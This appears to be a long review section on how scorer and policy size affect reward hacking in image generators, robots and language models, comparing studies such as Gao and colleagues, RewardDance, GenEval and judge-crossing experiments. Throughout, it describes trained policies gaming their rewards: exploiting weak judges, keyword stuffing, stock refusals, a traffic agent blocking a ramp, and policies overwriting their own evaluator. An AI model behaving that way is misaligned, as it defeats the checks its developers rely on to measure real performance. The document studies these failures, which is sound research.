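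In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind team used frozen CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters to train agents that find, lift and move objects in a virtual house. An agent received a reward of 1 only when the image matched the requested goal better than several other goals by a large enough margin. The simulator recorded whether the agent had actually succeeded, so the evaluation did not depend on a rater or another model. Larger scorers were more accurate on recorded episodes and produced better agents. The team saw no reward hacking, but they limit that statement to the length of training they used.

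In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) got much worse results on ten robot-arm tasks. An agent rewarded only for similarity to a sentence solved none of them, with or without the baseline correction. An agent rewarded 1 for real success and 0 otherwise averaged 37%. In the door-opening task, the arm trained on similarity moved to where the gripper should be once the door is open, without touching the handle. Fu and colleagues expect larger models to reduce such errors but not eliminate them, because the scorer wasn't trained on the task. They kept the scorer frozen and trained two small networks on top of it, using the real success signal. Combined with a better exploration method, this raised the average to 76%.

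### Image scorers from 1 to 26 billion parameters

The largest experiment on images is ByteDance's *RewardDance*, in which Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built five scorers from InternVL, a family of vision-language models. Each scorer is asked whether a new picture is better than a reference picture for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". They used the scorers to train FLUX.1-dev, a public generator with 12 billion parameters, and ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0, whose size is not public. They trained both with ReFL, which updates the generator using the scorer's gradient. In a separate test, they left Seedream's weights unchanged and used the scorers to choose among several unfinished pictures during generation.

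Human evaluators checked whether the finished pictures showed the main elements of 240 prompts, with a maximum score of 100. The table also gives each scorer's accuracy at picking the better of two pictures. "Familiar" pairs came from the same source as the scorer's training data, and "unfamiliar" pairs came from public datasets.

| Scorer | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | FLUX, trained | Seedream, trained | Seedream, selection only |
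|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 | 75.1 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

Seedream gained less than a point from the smallest scorer and almost eleven from the largest, as would be expected if the scorer's capability limited how much the model could improve. FLUX started lower and got more than half of its total gain from the smallest scorer. Its gains then levelled off with larger scorers, so something other than the scorer may have limited them.

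Wu and colleagues also trained a version of Seedream with about a fifth of the parameters. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter scorer with the 26-billion-parameter one raised the full model's score by 3.2 points and the small model's by 1.8, from 65.5 to 67.3. They conclude that larger generators need larger scorers to reach their potential. The result suggests this, but it comes from a single pair of models from one company.

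Wu and colleagues recommend accuracy on unfamiliar pictures as the main measure of a scorer, but the table supports this only in part. Ranking the five scorers by this measure matches the order of Seedream's results, whereas accuracy on familiar pictures wrongly places the 4-billion scorer below the 2-billion one. For FLUX, however, only accuracy on familiar pictures gives the right order. The 4-billion and 8-billion scorers are also practically tied on unfamiliar pictures, yet Seedream did two points better with the larger. Scorer drift is a good reason to expect unfamiliar pictures to matter, but five scorers are too few to establish which test is best.

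Some changes that did not alter the scorer's size had effects comparable to tripling it. Training the 8-billion-parameter scorer to explain its judgements raised Seedream's score from 81.6 to 83.6. The choice of reference pictures had a larger effect. Seedream scored 83.6 with the best two of sixteen pictures as references and 80.6 with the worst two.

### Reward variance as a sign of hacking

Wu and colleagues argue that large scorers also resist reward hacking. They measured the variance of the reward over windows of 1,000 training steps. Late in training, the variance almost disappeared with the 1-billion- and 2-billion-parameter scorers but stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter scorer. They interpret low variance as a sign that the policy has collapsed into producing uniform, high-scoring pictures, and high variance as a sign that it is still exploring.

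This inference is weak. The reward is a probability, so its variance must shrink as the average approaches 1. The variance can be as high as 0.25 when the average is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when the average is 0.99. A policy that earned high scores by doing the task well would therefore look the same as one that exploited the scorer's errors. High variance is ambiguous too. A scorer that returned random numbers would produce high variance but no useful training signal. And since each window covers many prompts, a policy could draw one fixed picture per prompt and still show high variance if some of those pictures scored well and others badly.

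The human scores in the table are better evidence. Training Seedream with the two smallest scorers did slightly worse than using the scorer only to select pictures, but training with the three largest did better, by 4.3 points at 26 billion parameters. Training changes the policy far more than selection does, so small scorers seem usable for light optimization but not heavy optimization. The comparison is not exact, because selection used a simpler version of each scorer without reference pictures. The scores were also taken at the end of training, so they don't show whether a policy never improved or improved and then deteriorated. To find out, people would have to rate pictures from several points in each run.

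Other teams also find that larger image scorers help. *PromptEcho* (2026) trained the generator Z-Image with two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as the scorer. The 32-billion-parameter version gave a net advantage of 26.8 percentage points in head-to-head comparisons, and the 8-billion version gave 18.3. In *SoliReward* (2025), scorers for generated video improved greatly between 1 and 8 billion parameters but little between 8 and 14 billion. On unfamiliar videos, the 14-billion scorer separated good from bad by a smaller margin than the 8-billion one. The paper suggests that the larger scorer may have had too little training data for its size.

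Making the scorer as large as the policy does not prevent reward hacking. *DiT-Reward* found that larger image generators can be adapted into better scorers. But when it built both the scorer and the policy from the same 2024 generator, reward hacking still appeared late in training, and the pictures matched their prompts less well.

### The fitted curves of 2022

The systematic study of scorer size began with text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far a policy can be optimized against a scorer before true quality starts to fall. Collecting human judgments at every step would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter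 policy against each scorer.

They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fit the gold model's score R, which is set to zero at the start:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

In both, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains run out. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α / 2β, with a height of α² / 4β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 with a height of 1, reached by choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the result worse. If β falls to 0.2, the height rises to 1.25 and the peak moves to about 1,400 answers.

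Larger scorers had lower values of β. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fit scorers of every size, so a larger scorer did not speed up the policy's learning but remained useful for longer. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to scorer drift, meaning the scorer's errors on outputs unlike its training data. Policy size mattered much less.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But the gold model shares its architecture with the scorers, and the experiments treat its mistakes as correct. The curves therefore describe how well small models imitate a larger one when answers are optimized against the small models. Human judgement could diverge from the scorer after less optimization.

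The amount of data mattered as well. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two scorers with the same error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well when optimized against, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

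√( min( log M, K ) )

If the quality of each answer follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is expected to be about σ√(2 log N) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest, so even perfect use of them could gain no more than about σ√(2 log 2M). A policy within a divergence of K can gain at most σ√(2K), by a separate argument. The smaller of the two limits applies, so allowing a divergence much larger than log M brings no benefit and risks over-optimization.

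Returns to data are very slow under this law. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reference and trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on its labels. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen3 family as the scorers. With clean labels and best-of-n selection, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain at each scorer size. A plain logarithm fit nearly as well, explaining 99.0% of the variation for the smallest scorer compared with the formula's 99.2%, so it is less certain that the formula has the right shape than that the gain grows slowly. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers from the existing policy, without training a new one.

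The law has no term for the scorer's size because the theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, so a comparison gives no information about answers it does not include. Real scorers generalise from the answers they have seen to new ones, and a larger model should do this better. The law is therefore consistent with the earlier results, since it describes a limit on the information in the labels, while scorer size affects how much of that information a scorer can use and how far it can extrapolate.

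### Accurate judges that train worse writers

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies on creative writing. A policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a frozen judge picked the better one, and training made the winner more likely. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes evaluated the results. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, judges that only named a winner became more useful as they grew, even beyond the size of the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned in writing first.

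The reasoning judges were more accurate than the others at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the policies trained on them had a lower peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In the comparison where judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning had raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy trained on that judge rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same step, the policy trained on the original judge was rated 542.

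A scorer's accuracy on old examples therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work as a reward. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is less certain. The 32-billion-parameter evaluator picks a winner without reasoning and was trained similarly to the higher-ranked judges, so it may share some of their errors. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with a different model, the result was inconclusive.

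### Small filters that produce better students

The strongest evidence against the importance of scorer size comes from research on training data. Developers of CLIP models start with billions of captioned images from the web and use an existing CLIP model to discard pairs whose captions don't match. In *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023), the best filter was a ViT-B/32, one of the smallest standard CLIP models, with about 150 million parameters. It kept the top 15% of 12.8 billion pairs. Two larger models trained on data it selected outperformed the filter itself. One about three times its size, trained on those pairs, classified 81.4% of the photographs in ImageNet correctly, and one about seven times its size, trained on a larger set from the same filter, reached 84.4%.

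A model's accuracy at recognising images only weakly predicted how well it filtered them. One filter performed as well as OpenAI's CLIP even though its ImageNet accuracy was 30% lower. Changing the filter's size brought little benefit. *The Devil is in the Details* (2023) likewise found that a much larger and more accurate CLIP model filtered no better than ViT-L/14.

The quality of the filter's training data mattered far more than the filter's size. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million carefully selected pairs and gradually replaced some of them with raw web data. The filters' own image recognition declined slowly, but they became much worse at filtering after even a small amount of contamination. In another comparison, two filters of the same ViT-B/32 design selected data from the same pool. Models trained on the data chosen by OpenAI's version reached 57.8% on ImageNet, while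 those trained on the improved version's selection reached 67.8%. About half of that gain came from tuning the filter on ImageNet and similar datasets, but the average over 38 tasks also rose, from 52.7% to 56.0%.

These results are good evidence that a scorer's training can matter more than its size. Among reward models, the closest parallel is TextVerifier, which has 0.36 billion parameters but detected malformed characters better than a scorer with 8 billion. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) also reports that its smaller scorers are competitive and that accuracy improves only gradually with size.

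The filters are weaker evidence against a capability ceiling, because a student learns from the images and captions that the filter keeps, not from the filter's scores. A caption may name a species of bird that the filter cannot recognise, and the student can still learn it. Also, nobody made the web images to score well on the filter, so it was never applied to outputs that training had pushed toward its errors. A policy trained on a reward has only the score and whatever it learned earlier. That earlier learning can be considerable, which makes weak-to-strong generalization possible, where a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. But if the policy has not already learned to distinguish the species, it cannot learn to do so from a scorer that gives them all the same score.

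## Experiments that vary the size of the model being trained

A more capable policy might exploit a fixed scorer more, because it can produce a wider range of outputs and is more likely to find one that the scorer misjudges. Or it might exploit the scorer less, because it can earn the reward more often by doing the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take the first view in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* and offer a theory of why reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter". Experiments that keep the scorer fixed and change the policy give conflicting results and measure exploitation in different ways.

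### Two language models and one small scorer

Gao and colleagues briefly tested policy size alongside their work on scorer size. They optimized GPT-3 policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter scorer, which was 100 times smaller than one policy and 500 times smaller than the other. The true score peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, although they had expected the larger one to over-optimize much faster. The gap between the proxy score and the true score, which they treat as a measure of exploitation, was also nearly the same. The larger policy started with a higher true score and gained less. A scorer with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

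For best-of-n, the KL distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on the number of answers n, so the two policies stopped benefiting at about the same n. In reinforcement learning, the larger policy moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps, so a comparison at equal steps would have measured the two policies at different points on their curves.

Gao and colleagues suggest that this kind of training mostly reweights what the starting model already produces, and that a larger starting model is simply better at imitating human demonstrations. They also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer strategically, so the pattern might not hold for more capable policies. Their main caveat is that they tried only two policy sizes. A footnote about contradictory internal findings is about a different result, how much data scorers of different sizes need.

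*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports evidence that a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimizes less than one with 1 billion, and *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites this evidence. The 2024 paper studied methods that train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. Because these methods have no frozen scorer to hold constant, the result provides little evidence about whether larger policies hack a fixed scorer less.

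### Agents that block traffic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found in four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability by changing the number of parameters, the length of training, how finely the agent could set its actions, and how noisy its observations were. With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and in four of those five cases the change was abrupt. In Riverraid, greater capability did not have this effect.

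In one traffic task, the policy controls a car about to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stop it on the ramp because merging would slow the many cars already on the highway. This raises the average speed, but the stopped car never finishes its commute.

The measurement is exact but rewards the wrong thing, as with the reward for pictures that compress badly. The agents also learned from scratch, so a small network may never have found the trick, whereas both of Gao and colleagues' policies began as fluent language models. One of the four kinds of "capability", the length of training, is an amount of optimization, so an agent that hacks more after longer training is consistent with Gao and colleagues' curves.

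### Three policies graded by a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the maximum daily dose". A frozen language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. The weaker of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of three frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

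Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the policy's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. For a policy with 7 billion parameters and the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain.

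The experiments varied policy size only on medical questions with the weak judge, adding policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. At all three sizes, the share of wrongly credited criteria began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each size had one run, and the larger policies trained for slightly fewer steps.

Policy size had no effect on the measure of hacking that covers only new credits. However, the total gap between proxy score and reference score was smaller for the larger policies, because all three policies ended with similar scores from the weak judge while the larger ones scored higher with the panel. By this measure, which is closer to the one Gao and colleagues used, larger policies hacked less.

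These are text judges, so it matters which of their errors a perception model would share. About 36% of the wrong credits were for answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% for answers where the judge filled in something unstated, and 29% for answers that matched the criterion too loosely. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in much the same proportions. Perception models make similar errors: CLIP can give a high score to a picture that has the requested objects in the wrong arrangement, and text readers often report the intended character when the drawn one is damaged. A policy can benefit from such errors just by producing half-finished work, which takes no special skill, and that is a reason to expect the flat result to carry over to them.

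The result is less likely to carry over to errors that depend on tiny pixel changes. Text judging has no close equivalent to the fine noise that image generators learn to produce when they follow a scorer's gradient, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether a larger generator would find such noise faster.

The rubrics themselves also had a fault, which applies more directly to perception models. About 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain. When the panel used the rubrics to compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against its starting model, it preferred the trained policy's answers on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the starting model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer and less accurate. An object detector has the same fault if it rewards the presence of a cup and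 ignores an erroneous second handle, however well it detects cups.

### Policies that answer questions about pictures

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models in a wider range of sizes, with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received a picture and a question, and had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. The reward was mostly a set of hand-written rules that could not process the picture.

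The experiments used three main rewards. The outcome reward depends on whether the question is labeled "risky" and whether the reply contains a refusal phrase. The answer reward adds credit for words shared with a reference answer. The evidence reward adds credit for naming objects from a list that a larger model extracted from the picture. It also adds a penalty for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

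The hacking rate is the share of replies that an evaluator classifies as reward hacking. The evaluator is Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the policies. Under its instructions, a reply counts as hacking if, for example, it ignores the question, refuses needlessly or gives a stock refusal. The table gives the rates on questions with clear labels.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
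|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Evidence, checked by keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The rate fell as the policy got larger under every reward. Even so, when the largest policy was trained with the outcome reward, the evaluator rated 55% of its replies below its starting model's replies to the same questions, compared with 26% for the answer reward.

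The hacking rate also includes bad replies that the starting model would have given anyway, and larger models probably start with fewer of them. Yao and colleagues therefore calculated a second rate using only replies that earned a higher reward than the starting model's. In several settings, including the 32-billion-parameter policy with the outcome and answer rewards, this second rate was higher than the first, so training had reinforced some of the bad replies.

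The reward design may explain why size helped. On a harmless question, the outcome reward is +1.5 for answering and −1.5 for refusing. A policy that can tell harmless pictures from risky ones gets the most reward by doing roughly the right thing. Some needless refusals may be failures to recognise what the picture shows, and larger models should make fewer of these mistakes.

One stress test gave no reward for understanding the picture. A reply scored 5 points if it was one exact refusal sentence, whatever the question, and most other replies lost a point. Between 2 and 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed at 48% to 53% with GRPO and at 67% to 68% with RLOO, a related algorithm. It fell clearly only with a third algorithm, DAPO, from 67% to 46%. Scale seems to help most when the policy can score well honestly.

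Adding visual evidence checked by keywords raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points at every size. With only 320 test questions, each difference could be due to chance, though the rate rose at all four sizes. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to keyword stuffing, since a reply can get credit for mentioning a knife without saying anything useful about it.

They then replaced the keyword check with Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the picture and judged whether the picture supported the reply. With this checker, adding visual evidence lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. But they tested the better checker on questions about charts and the keyword checker on the safety questions, so the task changed along with the checker. Qwen3-VL-235B was also the evaluator, so a policy trained on its judgments should score well. A reliable checker plausibly makes visual evidence helpful instead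 of harmful, but this comparison is weak support for that claim.

### Crossing policies with judges

Reward hacking may depend on the gap in capability between the policy and its scorer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue that hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy. In their baseline experiment at Google DeepMind, a policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class attempted competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker, frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy's accuracy started slightly below that, rose to 73%, then fell while its reward kept rising. Using an even weaker judge led to faster hacking.

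The peak of 73% is notable because the policy overtook its judge before starting to exploit it. But Kenton and colleagues varied the gap between the two by changing the judge. A worse judge would probably lead to faster hacking with any policy, so this doesn't show that the gap causes it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by crossing policies with judges. The policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved grade-school mathematics problems. Each judge received a problem and a solution but no correct answer, and its estimate that the solution was right became the reward. Wang measured hacking as

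h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and F₀ is that share before training. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions at first and 60% later, h is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. The table shows the average of h late in training and the step at which it first reached 0.3, for the four judges paired with both policies in the main experiment.

| Judge | h, 0.5B policy | h, 1.5B policy | Step, 0.5B policy | Step, 1.5B policy |
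|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 14 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.83 | 0.80 | 19 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.82 | 0.65 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 49 | 45 |

The choice of judge affected hacking far more than the policy's size did. Tripling the policy's size had little effect on the depth of hacking for three of the four judges, and the larger policy took longer to reach the threshold with both 3-billion-parameter judges. The 3-billion judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion policy than the 7-billion judge was of the 1.5-billion policy, yet the first pair reached the threshold about 2.6 times sooner, which goes directly against the gap explanation.

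The accepted errors were ordinary. For example, the strongest judge accepted a solution that correctly set up the sum of 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

With only 12 combinations of policy and judge, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's accuracy from that of the gap. The policies were also weak. No judge clearly improved them on new problems, and even training on correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by only about five points and did not detectably raise the smaller one's. Only one combination had a judge smaller than its policy (0.6 versus 1.5 billion parameters), and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Wang did not test a policy far more capable than its judge, which is the case that matters most for weak scorers.

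### Why the results differ

Policy size changes along with at least three other things in these experiments, and each of them can produce more or less hacking.

The amount of optimization is the most familiar confounder. A larger policy may move more or less far from its starting point than a smaller one in the same number of steps, so the result depends on whether researchers compare runs at equal steps, equal KL distance or equal proxy score. Gao and colleagues compared runs at equal KL distance, while Mahmoud and colleagues tracked training steps.

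Starting skill matters because a policy that already does the task well has less to gain from a crude scorer and more to lose. The larger Janus-Pro fits this pattern, since it got worse when trained on a preference score. But RewardDance's larger generator gained more than the smaller one from a better scorer. Skill can also protect a policy by making legitimate reward easy to get, as it seems to have done in the safety questions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty reward checks, reports that policies able to overwrite their own evaluator returned to hacking after early failures, most readily when legitimate reward was scarce.

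Whether a model needs to be capable to exploit a scorer's error depends on the kind of error. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. If each training step uses 64 outputs, as in Wang's runs, an exploit that the starting policy produces once in 1,000 outputs will turn up about once every 16 steps. An exploit produced once in a million outputs will turn up about once every 16,000 steps, so a run of 150 steps will almost certainly miss it.

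Reward errors are easy to exploit when they reward mistakes the policy already makes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained code-writing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on test suites that accept some wrong programs. Over the 400 training steps, the share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two model families and fell in the third. The models already wrote the same wrong programs before this training. A larger policy that writes fewer wrong programs should receive less of this reward.

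Some exploits are hard enough that a weak policy can barely produce them. The small networks apparently could not learn to stop a car on the ramp to speed up everyone else, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 was only just able to write "six turtles" across a picture. For exploits like these, more capable models should hack the reward more, and the hacking may start suddenly as capability increases.

Results also vary by chance between runs. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. With that much variation, a single run at each policy size can show a false trend or hide a real one.

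### An experiment that would separate the causes

A decisive test would train several sizes of one image generator with each of several frozen scorers from one family. Some scorers would have to be clearly less capable than the largest generators. Wang's design had no such scorers. Four generator sizes, four scorers and five random seeds would require 80 runs.

Before training, the researchers would measure how often each generator does the task correctly and how often it produces each known exploit, then match the generators on both. They could match starting skill by choosing prompts on which all sizes succeed equally often. A little fine-tuning could equalise the exploit rates, much as *Which Loopholes Get Found?* seeds its policies with different amounts of a pattern while leaving the judge unchanged. The exploits should include an easy one, such as leaving out something the prompt asks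 for, and a demanding one, such as producing legible lettering.

During training, researchers would save each generator at fixed numbers of steps, KL distances and proxy scores, and have people rate the pictures without knowing which run produced them. If larger generators still exploited the scorer more when matched on starting skill and how often they initially produced the exploit, policy size would have its own effect, perhaps through faster learning. If the difference disappeared, those two starting conditions would explain it, and developers could measure both before training.

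## Audits of old scoring models on the output of newer generators

In an audit, researchers have people judge existing pictures or texts and count how often a fixed scorer disagrees with them, as in the test of five scorers on 202 pairs of clean and malformed pictures. An audit involves no training, so the training algorithm, the KL penalty and the length of the run can't affect the result. Any disagreement comes from the scorer or the human raters.

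An audit doesn't show whether a policy trained on the scorer would find its errors. The audited pictures come from generators that weren't trained on the scorer's rewards, so they rarely include the outputs that such training would favour. If a scorer wrongly gives full marks to one ordinary picture in 500, an audit of 1,000 pictures would find about two errors and put the scorer's accuracy at 99.8%. A training run that draws 24 pictures per prompt would encounter the error about once every 21 prompts and reinforce it each time. A scorer that misjudges a fifth of all pictures at random would do poorly in an audit but would give the policy nothing consistent to exploit.

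### GenEval in 2023

The best-documented case is GenEval, the benchmark whose detector supplied the rewards for the Stable Diffusion model that Zhang and Liu examined. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 short prompts written from templates such as "a photo of a [COLOR] [OBJECT]". Each prompt specifies one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, or two objects in different colours. The objects all come from the 80 classes of COCO, a 2014 collection of labelled everyday photographs.

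The evaluator uses two frozen models. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO, finds the objects. The evaluator keeps detections with confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 when the prompt specifies how many objects to show, because the lower threshold led to overcounting. It checks positions by comparing the centres of the bounding boxes. To check colours, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to select a colour name. A picture counts as correct only if it passes every check. Both models are small by current standards. This version of CLIP has about 400 million parameters, and Mask2Former models have at most a little over 200 million.

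Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 pictures. GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of the pictures, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Where the annotators were unanimous, GenEval matched them 91% of the time. These are good results for an automatic evaluator, but a third of the pictures were existing web images rather than generated ones, and those should have suited a detector trained on photographs. The paper also reports that holes in an object cause errors in the colour check, that overlapping objects of the same kind can merge into one box, and that clip art is unlike anything in COCO. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) likewise find that GenEval often fails on artistic styles that are rare in the detector's training data.

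### Eight generators and one old detector

Two years later, *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on eight generators. Each generator produced one picture per prompt, and the six that had been trained on longer, rewritten prompts produced a second set from rewritten versions of the prompts. Three people judged whether each picture matched its original prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations. The table gives the percentages of pictures that GenEval and the human majority each counted as correct.

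| Generator | Year | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten | People, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2022 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SDXL | 2023 | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2024 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 2024 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 2025 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
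| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2025 | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval scored the oldest generator about two points too high and Gemini almost 18 points too low. It also ranked Gemini behind Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people rated Gemini best on the original prompts. New papers usually report gains of two or three points on this benchmark, far less than GenEval's error on Gemini.

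One of the errors involves the prompt for a dining table. COCO's photographs usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognised Stable Diffusion 2.1's table with a confidence of 0.91, but labelled Bagel's table a bench with a confidence of 0.86. GenEval marked Bagel's image as a failure because the detector found no dining table in it.

### What the gap measures

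The difference between the two scores is a net figure. As shares of all pictures,

GenEval score − human score = false accepts − false rejects

GenEval rejected 24.6% of Gemini's pictures on the original prompts, while people rejected only 6.9%. False accepts therefore can't exceed 6.9% of the pictures, and false rejects must lie between 17.7% and 24.6%, so at least 72% of GenEval's rejections were wrong. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, people rejected more than half the pictures, and the net difference between their rejection rate and GenEval's could be small because many errors of both kinds cancelled out.

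*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) later audited GenEval's rejections directly, using pictures from a system that edits or redraws each picture until a set of perception tools accepts it. GenEval rejected 227 of these pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) satisfied their prompts, including all 16 rejected on prompts for two objects, 32 of 36 on position, and 29 of 41 on colour. The judge was a model, not a person, and it did not check the pictures that GenEval accepted, so the audit can't give an overall error rate. The result is still consistent with the lower bound of 72% for Gemini.

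Kamath and colleagues call the widening gap *benchmark drift* and attribute it to changes in what generators' pictures look like. The table alone doesn't establish this, because an evaluator with constant error rates could also produce a widening gap. Suppose an evaluator always accepts 19% of bad pictures and rejects 20% of good ones. It would score Stable Diffusion 2.1 about two points too high, because false accepts would slightly outnumber false rejects. It would score Gemini about 17 points too low, because Gemini makes too few bad pictures for false accepts to offset the false rejects. The same error rates would give about 80% agreement with people on Stable Diffusion 2.1, close to the 83% that Ghosh and colleagues measured on their mixture.

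If the detector's error rates were constant, the gap between Bagel and Qwen-Image would be even larger than the one observed. The detector may therefore have been rejecting about a fifth of good pictures from the start, and better generators made this visible. The dining table example still shows that an unfamiliar composition can cause a rejection. To measure drift in the strict sense, researchers would need to report false accepts and false rejects separately for each generator.

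### False rejects as a reward

A developer who trains a strong generator on this evaluator faces mostly false rejects. Unlike an exploitable error, these leave the policy's pictures correct but move them back toward the photographs of 2014. Suppose the policy draws four good dining tables, and the detector gives a score of 1 to the two that stand among chairs, seen from above, and 0 to the two that stand alone, seen from the side. GRPO then makes the first composition more common and the second rarer, although both are correct. If the detector rejects all four, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

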